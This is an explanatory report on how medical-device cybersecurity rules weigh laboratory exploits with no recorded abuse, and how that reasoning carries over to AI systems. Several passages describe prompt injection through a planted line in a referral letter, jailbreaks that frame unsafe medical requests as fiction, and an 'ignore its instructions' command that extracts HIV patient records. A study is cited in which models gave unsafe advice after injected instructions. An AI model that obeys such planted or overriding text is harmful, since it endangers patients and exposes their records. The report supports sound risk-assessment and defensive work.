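# Laboratory exploits with no observed abuse: medical device risk rules and their application to AI vulnerabilities

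## The question and the terms it needs

Security researchers often find ways to make medical equipment do things it should not, usually in a laboratory, on a device with no patient attached. The manufacturer and the regulator then have to decide how urgent the problem is, often with no report that anyone has used the weakness to hurt someone. Developers of AI systems now face much the same decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has published guidance on device cybersecurity for more than a decade, so anyone writing rules for AI has existing ones to study first.

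In one hypothetical case, a researcher buys a second-hand infusion pump, the machine that meters a drug into a patient's vein, connects it to a test network and changes the dose from a laptop across the room. In another, a researcher hides an instruction in a referral letter and gives the letter to a test copy of a hospital's AI assistant, which then recommends a drug that would be dangerous for the patient described in the letter. Neither test involves a real patient, and nobody has a record of anyone doing either thing to one.

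Both findings closely resemble real cases. The American Hospital Association (2015) relayed an FDA alert about the Symbiq infusion pump, after its maker Hospira and an independent researcher had confirmed that an intruder could reach the pump through a hospital's network and change the dose. FDA knew of no injuries or unauthorised access in any health care setting, but still strongly encouraged hospitals to switch to other pumps as soon as possible. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran 216 simulated patient conversations with commercial chat models, involving no real patients. They inserted manipulative instructions into 108 of the conversations, and the models gave an unsafe or contraindicated recommendation in 102 of those.

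People can misread such a finding in two opposite ways. One is to treat the lack of observed abuse as a sign of safety. SecurityWeek quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, as saying that a lack of evidence of current exploitation "does not preclude" exploitation later. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a directive on patching for federal agencies, 42% of the vulnerabilities that attackers ever used were first used on the day of disclosure, and 75% within 28 days. A manufacturer that waits for the first report of abuse before starting work on a fix will often start too late.

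The opposite mistake is to treat every demonstration as an emergency. According to CISA data going back to 2019, attackers have used fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. Emergency measures also have drawbacks, and in a hospital some of these affect patients, for instance when staff have to swap a familiar pump for one they rarely use. Neither percentage is enough to settle the question for pumps or AI assistants, because both describe software in general and count only the attacks that somebody noticed and recorded.

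### Weaknesses, demonstrations and attacks

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to make a system do what it should not. For example, a pump might accept a new dose from any computer on the network without checking who sent it. The definition in FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) covers procedures and human behaviour as well as code, so a password shared by everyone on a ward would also qualify.

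A proof of concept is a demonstration, usually by researchers, that someone can exploit a vulnerability under test conditions. The program that changed the dose on the workbench is an example. Researchers and manufacturers often share proofs of concept because a working attack helps the manufacturer build a fix. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* accepts that a public proof of concept can make an attack more likely, but does not treat it as a sign that an attack has happened or will happen.

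Exploitation in the wild is the use of a vulnerability against real targets by someone without permission, such as a criminal who sends the workbench commands to the pumps of a working hospital. CISA also counts attempts that fail because the target was not vulnerable, and attacks on honeypots, which are decoy systems that defenders set up to draw intruders. It does not count research or scanning for weak systems, and it requires reliable evidence of exploitation. When a vulnerability is missing from the catalogue for want of such evidence, not even a failed attempt has come to light, though someone may have made one undetected.

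Exploitability is how easily someone could exploit a vulnerability, judged from the access, skill, privileges and tools that an attacker would need. A pump that anyone on the hospital network can command is more exploitable than one that an attacker has to open with a screwdriver. A high rating does not mean that attacks are likely. Attacks also depend on what someone stands to gain, so a trivial weakness may go unused for years while a well-funded group may pursue a difficult one at once. CISA does not use ease of exploitation as a criterion for adding a vulnerability to its catalogue.

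Severity is how bad the harm would be if someone exploited the vulnerability. FDA contrasts a weakness that affects a thermometer's reading with one that affects the dose from an insulin pump. Severity stays the same whether or not anyone has ever attacked. Device makers use a definition of risk from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a missing record of abuse can be evidence only about the probability. FDA sorts vulnerabilities by exploitability and severity into "controlled" risk, where the remaining risk of patient harm is acceptable, and "uncontrolled" risk, where it is unacceptable.

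In AI, a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its developer trained or configured it to refuse. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle in Health Systems* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who presents a request for unsafe medical advice as fiction or teaching material. Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI system reads, which the system follows as if it were an instruction, like the hidden line in the referral letter. Goh and colleagues note that imported clinical notes could also contain such text.

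According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), prompt injection is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so anyone who can supply data can also try to supply instructions. NIST compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone enters database commands where ordinary data is expected.

### Attacks on a user and misuse by a user

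The referral letter and the fictional framing differ in who is attacking whom. NIST builds its classification partly on this point. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's own user, and jailbreaks are of this kind. An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, and in many cases the user is the one who gets hurt. (Both NIST and Goh and colleagues also speak of "direct prompt injection" when a user types the overriding instruction. Without an adjective, prompt injection means the planted, indirect kind throughout.)

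The device rules cover something close to an attack on a user, in which an outsider interferes with a machine and harms the person relying on it. The pump fits that description, and the poisoned referral letter fits it almost as well. Misuse by a user is harder to place, because the user gets the output they wanted and the harm may fall on a stranger who has never used the system. FDA defines patient harm as injury or damage to the health of patients, including death. A jailbreak that helps someone injure a person who is not a patient falls outside that definition, however severe the injury.

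The difference also affects how much we can infer from an absence of reported abuse. The victim of an attack on a device has a motive to complain, if they or their doctor notice that something went wrong. A user who jailbreaks a model for their own ends has good reason to keep quiet, so a report has to come from the developer's monitoring or from someone the output later harms. The term "exploitation in the wild" is also hard to apply to jailbreaks. CISA's definition requires that someone ran malicious code without the permission of the system's owner, but a person who jailbreaks a public chatbot usually has an account and permission to type into it, though not permission to get that particular answer.

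The defences also differ. NIST lists banning users who appear to have malicious intentions as a possible response to direct attacks. Banning the doctor who opened the referral letter would not help, because the doctor is not the attacker.

Most jailbreaks are misuse by a user and most prompt injections are attacks on a user, but the technique alone does not determine which one a case is, so each case is worth checking. Goh and colleagues describe a user who tells a poorly secured hospital system to ignore its instructions and list every patient with HIV. The user types the command, as in a jailbreak, but the victims are the other patients whose records the system holds. A patient who coaxes a chatbot into giving reckless advice about their own illness is both misusing the system and at risk.

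### Who acts, when, and under which rules

The manufacturer designs the device, assesses vulnerability reports and issues fixes. FDA reviews many devices before sale and monitors them afterwards. Standards bodies, such as ISO and the American association AAMI, write the technical documents that manufacturers use to manage risk. Hospitals run the networks that the devices connect to, and they can often reduce a risk before a fix exists, for example by disconnecting a pump. Independent security researchers report many of the vulnerabilities. AI developers are new to this group, since the company that trains a general-purpose model is often neither the maker of the medical product built on it nor the hospital that uses it. *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* (Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about cloud computing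 companies, which some devices now rely on although FDA does not regulate them.

Chase and colleagues report that FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,357 entries at the end of September 2025, more than three quarters of them in radiology. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chat assistants, were not widely used inside devices. Hospitals may also use them for jobs not directly related to a device, such as writing up visits. Whether the assistant with the referral letter is a medical device therefore depends largely on its intended use. The device rules apply to it directly if it is one, and only by analogy otherwise.

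Those rules divide a device's life into two periods. Premarket is the period before sale, when the manufacturer designs the device and, for many products, applies to FDA, and postmarket is everything after that. The division exists because some problems show up only in use, and FDA explains that new safety information may emerge once a device reaches more patients and a broader range of clinicians. A laboratory exploit can turn up in either period. Before sale, it typically comes from a penetration tester, someone the manufacturer has asked to attack the product, and the design may still be fairly easy to change. After sale, devices with the same flaw may be in use in thousands of hospital rooms.

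A device has no record of abuse before it is sold, so the lack of a record at that stage provides no information about the device. Software that the manufacturer bought from another company may well have a record. FDA's current premarket guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), recommends that manufacturers design out any vulnerability in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue.

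The rules also differ in legal force. Statutes are binding, including section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022. Since March 2023, a company that applies to market a "cyber device" has had to show how it meets the section's cybersecurity requirements. A cyber device is, roughly, one whose software can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The Act prohibits failing to maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of the device's security.

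FDA guidance describes the agency's current thinking and is not legally binding. FDA says that "should" in these documents means recommended, not required. A manufacturer may use another approach if it satisfies the law. In practice, few companies will want to ignore the views of the agency that reviews their applications, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advises them to check their practices against the new guidance. Much of what FDA has written about weighing a vulnerability that nobody has yet exploited is guidance.

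A voluntary standard is weaker still unless a regulation adopts it. FDA incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in device companies, into its regulations effective 2 February 2026. ISO 14971, the standard for device risk management, remains voluntary in the United States.

### How much an empty record should count

Two US agencies give different weight to whether attackers have already used a vulnerability. CISA tells federal agencies to fix the vulnerabilities that attackers have used before the thousands that may never be attacked, so the record of abuse nearly decides the order of work. FDA holds that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from historical data, and it asks manufacturers to look at exploitability instead. It adds that if a penetration tester could exploit a vulnerability, attackers will probably find it easier to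 do so as the device ages. The disagreement comes partly from the agencies' different jobs. CISA helps administrators rank a very long list of patches across whole networks, while FDA addresses the maker of one product that may be keeping someone alive.

Suppose two vulnerabilities are equally easy to exploit and would do equally severe harm, but attackers are known to have used only one of them. Should the other get a lower priority, and if so, how much lower? If the device rules are sound on this point for an infusion pump, are they also sound for an AI system, where the attacker may be the user and the person harmed may not be a patient?

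## ISO 14971 and the security standards when the chance of attack cannot be estimated

Device manufacturers generally manage risk with ISO 14971, and the security standards for devices build on it. Its method works well for parts that break at a steady rate, but it is hard to apply to deliberate attacks because nobody can measure how often people will decide to attack. Standards bodies have dealt with this problem in several ways, most of which give a device little credit for having no recorded abuse.

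### From hazard to harm

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment (ISO, 2019). This definition is wider than FDA's definition of patient harm because it covers nurses, visitors and anyone else a device might hurt.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation exists when people, property or the environment are exposed to one. A syringe of morphine in a locked cupboard is a hazard. If a pump pushes that morphine into a patient's vein ten times too fast, the patient is in a hazardous situation. If the patient then stops breathing, harm has occurred.

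Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer starts with the device's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by ISO's definition may be deliberate. It identifies the hazards and the events that could turn each one into a hazardous situation, then estimates the risk. If the risk exceeds the manufacturer's own criteria for acceptable risk, it adds safeguards, checks whether they create new risks, and evaluates the remaining risk. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting information and act on anything relevant to safety. The standard requires objective criteria but sets no acceptable level of risk, so two manufacturers could judge the same flaw differently and both comply.

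The 2019 edition of ISO 14971, which ISO confirmed in March 2025, explicitly includes data and systems security among the risks it covers. An annex, quoted in the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society handbook *Software as a Medical Device*, explains that the drafters wanted to keep readers from thinking that security risks need a separate process, though they allowed for separate standards with their own methods.

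### A stuck valve and an intruder

Manufacturers commonly split the probability of harm into two parts. P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm:

probability of harm = P1 × P2

In an invented example, a valve in an infusion pump sticks open in 1 of every 20,000 infusions and lets the drug run freely into the patient, so P1 is 0.00005. One in ten of these overdoses kills the patient, so P2 is 0.1. The probability of a death from this cause is therefore 0.000005 per infusion, or 1 in 200,000.

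The manufacturer can place that figure on a scale. Elahi (2022), in *Safety Risk Management for Medical Devices*, gives a five-band scale for rating failures that works equally well for harm. "Frequent" means at least 1 in 1,000, the next three bands each cover a tenfold drop, and "improbable" means less than 1 in a million. The figure for the stuck valve falls in the fourth band, "remote". Suppose the manufacturer accepts a fatal outcome only if it is improbable. The pump does not meet that criterion, so the engineers add an independent sensor that catches nine out of ten stuck valves and clamps the line. P1 drops to 0.000005 and the probability of a death to 1 in 2 million, which the manufacturer can accept.

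The manufacturer can estimate those numbers by testing a few hundred valves on a bench until they stick, searching its service records, and asking clinicians how often such an overdose kills.

Now suppose the drug runs too fast because an intruder has sent a command over the hospital's network. P2 is still about 0.1, because the patient's body reacts to the drug the same way whatever opened the valve, though it may be higher because an intruder can choose the dose and the patient. P1 now depends on the chance that someone tries and the chance that the attempt succeeds. A laboratory exploit is good evidence about success but much weaker evidence about whether anyone will try. If the command worked every time on the workbench, it will probably work on a similar pump with the same settings.

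Without an estimate of how often attackers will try, the probability of a death could fall almost anywhere on the scale. If every attempt succeeds and 1 in 10 successful attacks causes a death, an attempt during 1 infusion in 100 gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, which counts as frequent. An attempt during 1 infusion in a million gives a probability of 1 in 10 million, which is well within the improbable range. Blue Goat Cyber, a device security company, says the estimate is missing because a deliberate attacker has no failure rate. Manufacturers cannot use bench tests to predict how many criminals will target their pumps next year.

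The sensor also becomes harder to rely on, because its nine-in-ten figure is for valves that stick by accident. If the sensor takes commands from the same network, an intruder may be able to switch it off first. Accidental sticking affects one pump at a time, but an intruder who can command one pump can perhaps command every pump of that model in the building.

### Evaluating a risk without a probability

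If a manufacturer cannot estimate the probability of harm, ISO 14971 requires it to list the possible consequences and use the list when it evaluates and controls the risk. Clause 5.5.3 of the companion guide, ISO/TR 24971 (ISO, 2020), covers such risks, and the approach is to evaluate them by severity.

For the networked pump, the list of consequences might include a fatal overdose, a dose too small to control the patient's pain, and a pump that stops and sounds an alarm. The manufacturer can tolerate a consequence that would be trivial even if it happened every day, but a possible death calls for safeguards even though nobody can say how likely it is.

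The guide deals separately with random faults, systematic faults and security vulnerabilities. A random fault is one like the stuck valve. A systematic fault is a design mistake, present in every unit, that causes trouble whenever the same conditions recur. Many security vulnerabilities also begin as design mistakes, but an attacker can create those conditions on purpose. According to PMDA's *ISO/TR 24971 Ed.2*, an overview from Japan's device regulator, the guide's Annex F on security was new in this edition.

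Another option is to replace the missing probability with a cautious estimate. In its 2016 guidance, FDA describes the conventional approach as using a reasonable worst-case estimate or setting the probability to one by default. FDA accepts this approach but prefers scoring tools. If P1 is set to one, the probability of a death from the networked pump equals P2, which is 1 in 10.

The default differs from judging on severity alone because P2 still counts. An overdose that kills one patient in ten ranks above an overdose that kills one in a thousand, although both can be fatal. Neither method considers whether attackers have used the vulnerability, and under the default, a lack of observed attacks cannot reduce a probability that the manufacturer has already fixed at one.

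### The same convention for software failure

Software bugs present a similar problem. Unlike wear in a valve, a bug is in every copy from the first day and shows up whenever the right conditions occur, so testers cannot easily give it a failure rate. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for device software, required manufacturers to treat a malfunction as certain if a hazard could result from software not behaving as specified. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, quotes the drafters' reason, which was that nobody agreed on how to calculate the probability using traditional statistical methods.

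Some readers applied the rule more broadly than intended. Georg Heidenreich, who followed the committee's discussions, told the Johner Institute that the 100% figure served only to assign a safety class (A, B or C), which determines how much design and testing work the standard requires. The figure was never meant to show whether the finished product's risk was acceptable, and the 2015 amendment wrote that limit into the text. Medical Device HQ's *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications* counts the point among the most misunderstood in the field, since people still set the probability of harm itself to 100% and forget that it has two parts.

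The Johner Institute objects to the broader reading on practical grounds. If the manufacturer of a program that tells a nurse which drug to give assumes that the program always shows the wrong drug, the probability of harm is between 1% and just under 100%. Hardly any stand-alone software could pass under that assumption. The institute instead suggests that manufacturers assume at most one defect in 100 uses for new software that they have developed and tested properly, and a rate at least ten times lower for software with a good record in service.

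That rule of thumb is difficult to extend to attacks because it describes ordinary use, in which a dangerous input turns up by chance, whereas an attacker looks for the dangerous input and then sends it. A bug that would appear by accident once in a million uses may appear on the attacker's first attempt. A manufacturer can therefore have good reason to assume a low rate of software failure without having shown that attacks are unlikely to succeed.

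The published version of IEC 62304 is still the 2006 text with its 2015 amendment. A second edition has been in preparation for years. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) described it in October as a draft that manufacturers cannot yet use to claim conformity. In July the Johner Institute expected a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. According to *BS EN IEC 62304*, the project page of the British standards body BSI, the new edition would extend the scope to health software in general, including software that uses AI.

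Kaestner and Furlong explain in *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304* that, under the draft, manufacturers would still assume a 100% probability that the software contains defects, but could argue for a lower likelihood that a defect causes a failure if they can justify it. Manufacturers who cannot put a number on P1 should assume the highest probability level. Kaestner, who has worked on the standard since 2013, warns that the wording may change.

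### A security process beside the safety process

The American association AAMI has gone furthest in giving security its own method. Its technical information report TIR57, first issued in 2016, follows ISO 14971 chapter by chapter and adds the relevant security work to each. The Johner Institute notes that TIR57 widens the definition of harm to include reduced effectiveness and breaches of data and systems security. A theft of patient records therefore counts as harm in the security process even if nobody is hurt.

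Under TIR57, a manufacturer lists what an attacker might want to reach, such as the device, its data and the networks around it. It then lists the threats and vulnerabilities, and estimates the risk for each pairing of threat and vulnerability. The annexes recommend studying attackers' types, motives and abilities, and sort attackers into six levels, with states in the top two. This informs the manufacturer's reasoning, but it still has to estimate a probability, which the Johner Institute regards as the hard part.

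Manufacturers have to coordinate the safety and security processes because a safeguard in one can create a hazard in the other. An extra password prompt makes a device harder to misuse but delays a nurse who needs the device immediately. TIR57 gives safety more weight than security in an emergency.

AAMI (2023) issued SW96 as a full standard, and FDA recognises it. SW96 sets requirements for security risk management within the ISO 14971 process, and manufacturers are to use it with TIR57. According to Blue Goat Cyber, SW96 replaces probability with exploitability. Todd (2024), an engineer with 29 years in medical product development, explains that a manufacturer can apply this by assuming the attack will occur, whatever the attacker's motive or the target's value, and then rating how easy the attack would be.

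Todd recommends a five-level scale because scoring every line of an assessment on the factors in CVSS, the usual scoring system for vulnerabilities, would take too long. In a "very easy" attack, someone with no technical knowledge might read patient data on a web page that never logs users out. An attack is "difficult" if it takes real expertise, for example to copy a device's internal software, work out how it functions, alter it and load it back. In a "near impossible" attack, the attacker might first have to obtain an encryption key from a highly secured area.

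The severity rating uses the same scale as the safety assessment, so that a death counts equally in both. Todd gives the example of a pump that accepts its default settings file over Wi-Fi without encryption. An attacker could intercept the file, change the limits and cause an overdose, so the threat's severity is high. The manufacturer rates each threat before and after adding safeguards to see how much they have achieved.

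The manufacturer then adds any remaining risk of patient harm to the ISO 14971 file and weighs it, along with all the other risks, against the device's benefits. RAPS advises updating the safety assessment whenever a new vulnerability introduces a risk it did not cover. A risk that threatens only the business, such as the theft of company secrets, stays in the security assessment, and Todd wants it clearly marked as different from a risk to patients.

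The safety file may rank risks by probability, and an exploitability rating such as "easy" is not a probability. A manufacturer could treat "easy" as "frequent", or set P1 (the probability that a hazardous situation occurs) to one and estimate the probability of harm from P2 (the probability that the situation leads to harm) alone. Any finer conversion would require the guess about attackers' behaviour that the exploitability scale was supposed to avoid.

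### Likelihood in European and international guidance

The European Union's guidance on device cybersecurity, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2019-16 rev. 1* (2020), also describes separate processes for security and safety risk management, and has an annex on how they relate. Eurosmart's *Cybersecurity for medical devices* reports that manufacturers need to distinguish the two. The guidance still uses ISO's definition of risk and, according to RegDesk, applies it to all types of risk. A manufacturer that rates only exploitability in its security assessment should therefore be ready to explain to a European reviewer how that rating substitutes for a probability.

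The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which FDA and other national regulators develop common guidance, published *Principles and Practices for Medical Device Cybersecurity*, known as N60, in 2020. N60 is based on ISO 14971, so its underlying definition of risk still includes probability. For a particular vulnerability, however, it directs manufacturers to assess exploitability and the severity of patient harm, much as FDA does.

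### Whether a default of one leaves anything to rank

One objection to setting P1 to one by default is that it makes triage impossible. Suppose a manufacturer has 200 vulnerabilities that could each contribute to a death, and its engineers can fix ten a month. If P1 is one for all 200, the vulnerabilities cluster at the top of the list. The engineers may then fix a flaw that requires a stolen encryption key before one that a visitor could exploit from the waiting room. With CISA's method, they would at least know to start with the vulnerabilities that attackers have already used.

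For a manufacturer that applies the default literally, the objection is largely right. Differences in P2 help a little, but P2 concerns what happens to the patient and has nothing to do with how hard the attack is. The approach in SW96 avoids most of the problem because the manufacturer assumes only that someone will try. How easily the attempt would succeed still varies from one vulnerability to the next. Todd combines the two ratings in a matrix, shown here with S5 as the most severe outcome:

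| Severity | Near impossible | Difficult | Average | Easy | Very easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | Moderate | High | High | Very high | Very high |
| S4 | Moderate | Moderate | High | High | Very high |
| S3 | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High | High |
| S2 | Low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| S1 | Very low | Very low | Low | Low | Low |

Two potentially fatal flaws can now get different ratings. The flaw that requires the stolen key is a moderate risk, while one that anyone with basic computer skills could exploit is a very high risk. RAPS suggests shortening the list further by grouping vulnerabilities with the same route of attack and the same effect, which may reduce dozens of nearly identical entries to one.

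The matrix is Todd's example, and a manufacturer may create its own. It is also coarse, since the 200 potentially fatal flaws would all fall into only three ratings, and none could rank below moderate however hard the attack was. The ratings also depend heavily on who judges the difficulty, because an attack that looks difficult to a pump designer may be routine for a professional intruder.

A flaw's rating can change without any attack. Todd's example of an "average" attack relies on a publicly available tool, so a flaw that used to take expertise to exploit may move from difficult to average if a researcher publishes a working tool for it. That raises the risk from moderate to high at severity S4, but makes no difference at S5, where the risk is already high.

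The matrix has no column for actual attacks, so two flaws that are equally easy to exploit and equally severe get the same rating even if attackers have used only one of them. Todd lists a customer's report of a security event among the reasons to update an assessment, and the scope of SW96, as GlobalSpec reproduces it, stresses proactive monitoring for threats after a device goes on sale. A report of abuse can therefore lead a manufacturer to reassess a flaw and raise its rating, but years without a report do not lower it. If the manufacturer can fix only one of two equally rated flaws this month, it would be sensible to start with the one that attackers have used, and the matrix allows this.

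## How FDA guidance classes a vulnerability with no known exploitation

FDA asks manufacturers to class every vulnerability in a marketed device as either a controlled or an uncontrolled risk. Like Todd's matrix, the method is based on exploitability and severity, and it does not separately consider whether attacks have occurred. The class largely determines how fast the manufacturer has to act and whether it has to report to FDA. The absence of known incidents matters only at a later step, the reporting of a fix, where FDA asks about harm to patients rather than attacks.

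The main text is FDA's 2016 postmarket guidance, which is still in force. FDA's premarket guidance of February 2026 refers manufacturers to it for advice on assessing exploitability and for examples of both kinds of risk. In June, Bloomberg Government described the newer guidance as a supplement to the 2016 guidance. FDA seems to be focused on other topics for now, since the top priorities that Taylor (2026) lists in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* concern AI-enabled devices, generative AI and surgical robots. The 2016 guidance applies to any marketed device that contains software, including phone apps that count as devices and old equipment still in use. It does not apply to investigational devices.

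### From a finding to a verdict

The process starts with what FDA calls a cybersecurity signal, which is any information that points to a possible or confirmed vulnerability or exploit. A signal can come from a customer's complaint, the manufacturer's own tests, a government alert or a security researcher. A laboratory demonstration therefore starts the same process as a report of an attack. FDA wants manufacturers to deploy safeguards "early and prior to exploitation".

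The manufacturer should already have defined the device's essential performance, which is the clinical function whose loss or decline beyond the manufacturer's limits would create an unacceptable risk. For an infusion pump, this would include delivering the right dose at the right rate. FDA says that concern about patient harm depends on how a vulnerability could affect safety and essential performance, not on its existence alone. Manufacturers still need to assess the future impact of vulnerabilities that seem harmless today.

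The manufacturer next rates the vulnerability's exploitability. FDA prefers a scoring tool to a default probability of one, and wants the manufacturer to use the score to help decide how urgently to respond.

FDA gives version 3.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as an example tool and lists eleven factors from it. Several cover whether the attack works over a network or needs physical access, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to act first. Others cover the attack's effects, such as whether an attacker could read data, alter it, or make the system unavailable. The rest cover the available fixes, confidence in the vulnerability report, and the maturity of the exploit code.

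Laboratory work directly affects the maturity factor, which has four grades: unproven, proof-of-concept, functional and high. A researcher who shows that an attack works moves the vulnerability out of "unproven", even if no one ever uses the attack on a hospital. None of the eleven factors measures how many real attacks have occurred, although a tool that criminals already use would presumably fall into one of the upper grades.

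FDA warns manufacturers to consider carefully how a scoring tool weights its factors. CVSS was not designed to assess harm to patients, and a loss of confidentiality raises its score even though FDA does not regard exposed records as patient harm. A manufacturer that relied on the total score alone could fix a leak of appointment data before a flaw that lets an intruder silence an alarm.

Severity has its own scale. FDA suggests five levels, taken from the 2007 edition of ISO 14971:

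| Level | What would happen to the patient |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Inconvenience or temporary discomfort |
| Minor | Temporary injury or impairment that needs no professional medical treatment |
| Serious | Injury or impairment that needs professional medical treatment |
| Critical | Permanent impairment or life-threatening injury |
| Catastrophic | Death |

The 2016 definition of patient harm begins with "physical injury". The 2026 glossary drops the word "physical", which arguably leaves more room for psychological harm.

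The manufacturer then combines the two ratings in a matrix, with exploitability on one axis and severity on the other. FDA offers its matrix as an example and expects each manufacturer to set up a process suited to its own product. Some combinations are easy to judge. A flaw that is very hard to exploit and could cause only discomfort is a controlled risk, while one that anybody on the network could use to kill a patient is uncontrolled. FDA concedes that other cases may be less clear, but recommends that manufacturers still class every risk as either controlled or uncontrolled.

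Todd's matrix has five ratings, so this forced choice between two classes loses information. FDA probably forces the choice because the legal consequences also come in two kinds, and a manufacturer cannot partly report a correction. The drawback is that two flaws just either side of the line get very different treatment, and the manufacturer that draws the line also has to pay for the fix. FDA's main safeguard against self-serving classifications is to ask manufacturers to define and document their process, including the criteria for acceptable risk.

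The manufacturer classes the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after it has taken existing safeguards into account. These safeguards include compensating controls, which lie outside the device's design. In FDA's example, an intruder could interfere with a device through the hospital network, but the device works safely without a network connection. The manufacturer tells hospitals to configure the network so that outsiders cannot reach the device, which reduces the risk even though the flaw remains.

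If the risk is controlled, FDA regards the fix as a routine update or patch, which is a type of device enhancement. The manufacturer generally does not have to report it as a correction, and FDA typically does not need to review it in advance. FDA still encourages manufacturers to reduce such risks further.

If the risk is uncontrolled, the manufacturer should remediate it as quickly as possible, tell customers what they can do in the meantime, and normally report to FDA. In FDA's view, a device that stays unremediated may have a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm to health. FDA may then treat the device as violating the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, even if no one has attacked it.

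### What FDA's examples show about exploitation

FDA illustrates each class with four hypothetical cases. It does not sort them by whether anyone had exploited the vulnerability, but its descriptions give enough detail to do so:

| | Controlled risk | Uncontrolled risk |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploitation | Malware on a blood gas analyser; malware on the PC of a class III device | A flaw in the manufacturer's own software, exploited in an incident that may have contributed to a patient's death |
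| No known exploitation | A database setting that exposes patient records; an open communication port on a device that blocks remote firmware downloads | Open communication ports on a device that accepts unauthorised firmware; a hardcoded password in a class III implant; a publicly known flaw that the manufacturer unknowingly built into a class II device |

The implant in the table is a Class III device, the highest-risk class, and could be a pacemaker or a defibrillator. A researcher tells its manufacturer that a password fixed in the software could let an unauthorised person reprogram it. The manufacturer knows of no exploitation and rates exploitability as moderate. It still classes the risk as uncontrolled, because the result could be permanent impairment, a life-threatening injury or death. It distributes an emergency patch within 60 days.

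The class II device meets its specifications, nobody has reported a malfunction or an injury, and there is no evidence of exploitation. However, the flaw introduces a new way for the device to fail that affects its essential performance, and nothing in the design prevents this. The manufacturer concludes that the risk is uncontrolled. It has no patch ready, so within 30 days it tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks, and it considers the risk controlled once they have done so. It does not consider disconnection a workable long-term solution, and it distributes a patch within 60 days of learning of the flaw.

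Open ports appear in both columns because the two devices differ in design. In both cases, the manufacturer learns that a device has an unused communication port open. One device blocks remote loading of unauthorised firmware (the device's built-in software), so an attacker would need physical access, and the risk is controlled. The other device lacks this protection, so its risk is uncontrolled. FDA mentions no attack in either case, and for the unprotected device it adds that there are no reported deaths or serious adverse events.

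In both malware cases, hostile software is running on medical equipment, but the manufacturer classes the risk as controlled because safety and essential performance are unaffected. In the first, a user of a blood gas analyser fears that malware may be altering the data. The manufacturer investigates and confirms that malware is present, but finds that it does not manipulate data stored in the device or passing through it. In the second, malware on a PC attached to a class III device has been collecting information about internet browsing.

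In FDA's scheme, exploitation is neither necessary nor sufficient for an uncontrolled risk. FDA classes the risks in the implant and the class II device as uncontrolled, though it states that the manufacturer knew of no exploitation in either case. The malware cases show that exploitation is not sufficient, but this depends partly on what counts as exploitation. FDA defines an exploit as an event that could affect a device's safety or essential performance, or that uses the device to compromise something connected to it. Harmless malware might not meet that definition, although it is exploitation in the wild in the ordinary sense.

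The reasoning in the malware cases is also easier to question than the reasoning about the implant. The malware on the analyser did not tamper with the data, but other malware could get in the same way and do so. Investigating what one infection did therefore gives much weaker evidence about the vulnerability that let it in than about the infection itself. FDA partly addresses this by having the manufacturer tell users how to remove the malware and then add further layers of defence. A cautious manufacturer would also rate the vulnerability separately, based on the worst harm to a patient that software installed through it could cause.

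In the case of the patient who may have died from exploitation, the manufacturer learned of the vulnerability only through the attack, when a hospital reported that a device had failed and a patient had been harmed. The manufacturer then has to judge whether the malfunction would be likely to cause or contribute to a serious injury or death if it happened again. The implant's manufacturer also had to judge what might happen in the future, but it had no attack to investigate.

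FDA wrote these examples to show manufacturers how to reason, so the counts in the table don't show how often such cases occur. The examples are still the most specific evidence of how FDA expects manufacturers to treat a lack of reported harm or exploitation. In the uncontrolled cases, FDA mentions this lack, using "although" or "however", and has the manufacturer conclude that the risk is uncontrolled anyway.

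### Where an absence of harm counts

A regulation, 21 CFR part 806, requires manufacturers to report certain corrections and removals of devices to FDA promptly. A manufacturer that fixes an uncontrolled risk would ordinarily have to report it under this part. FDA does not intend to enforce the requirement, however, if the manufacturer meets all of these conditions:

- It knows of no deaths or serious adverse events associated with the vulnerability.
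- Within 30 days of learning of the vulnerability, it tells customers and users, identifies interim compensating controls, and draws up a plan to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.
- Within 60 days of learning of the vulnerability, it fixes the problem, validates the change, and distributes the fix.
- It actively participates in an information-sharing organisation for device vulnerabilities, and gives that organisation its messages to customers.

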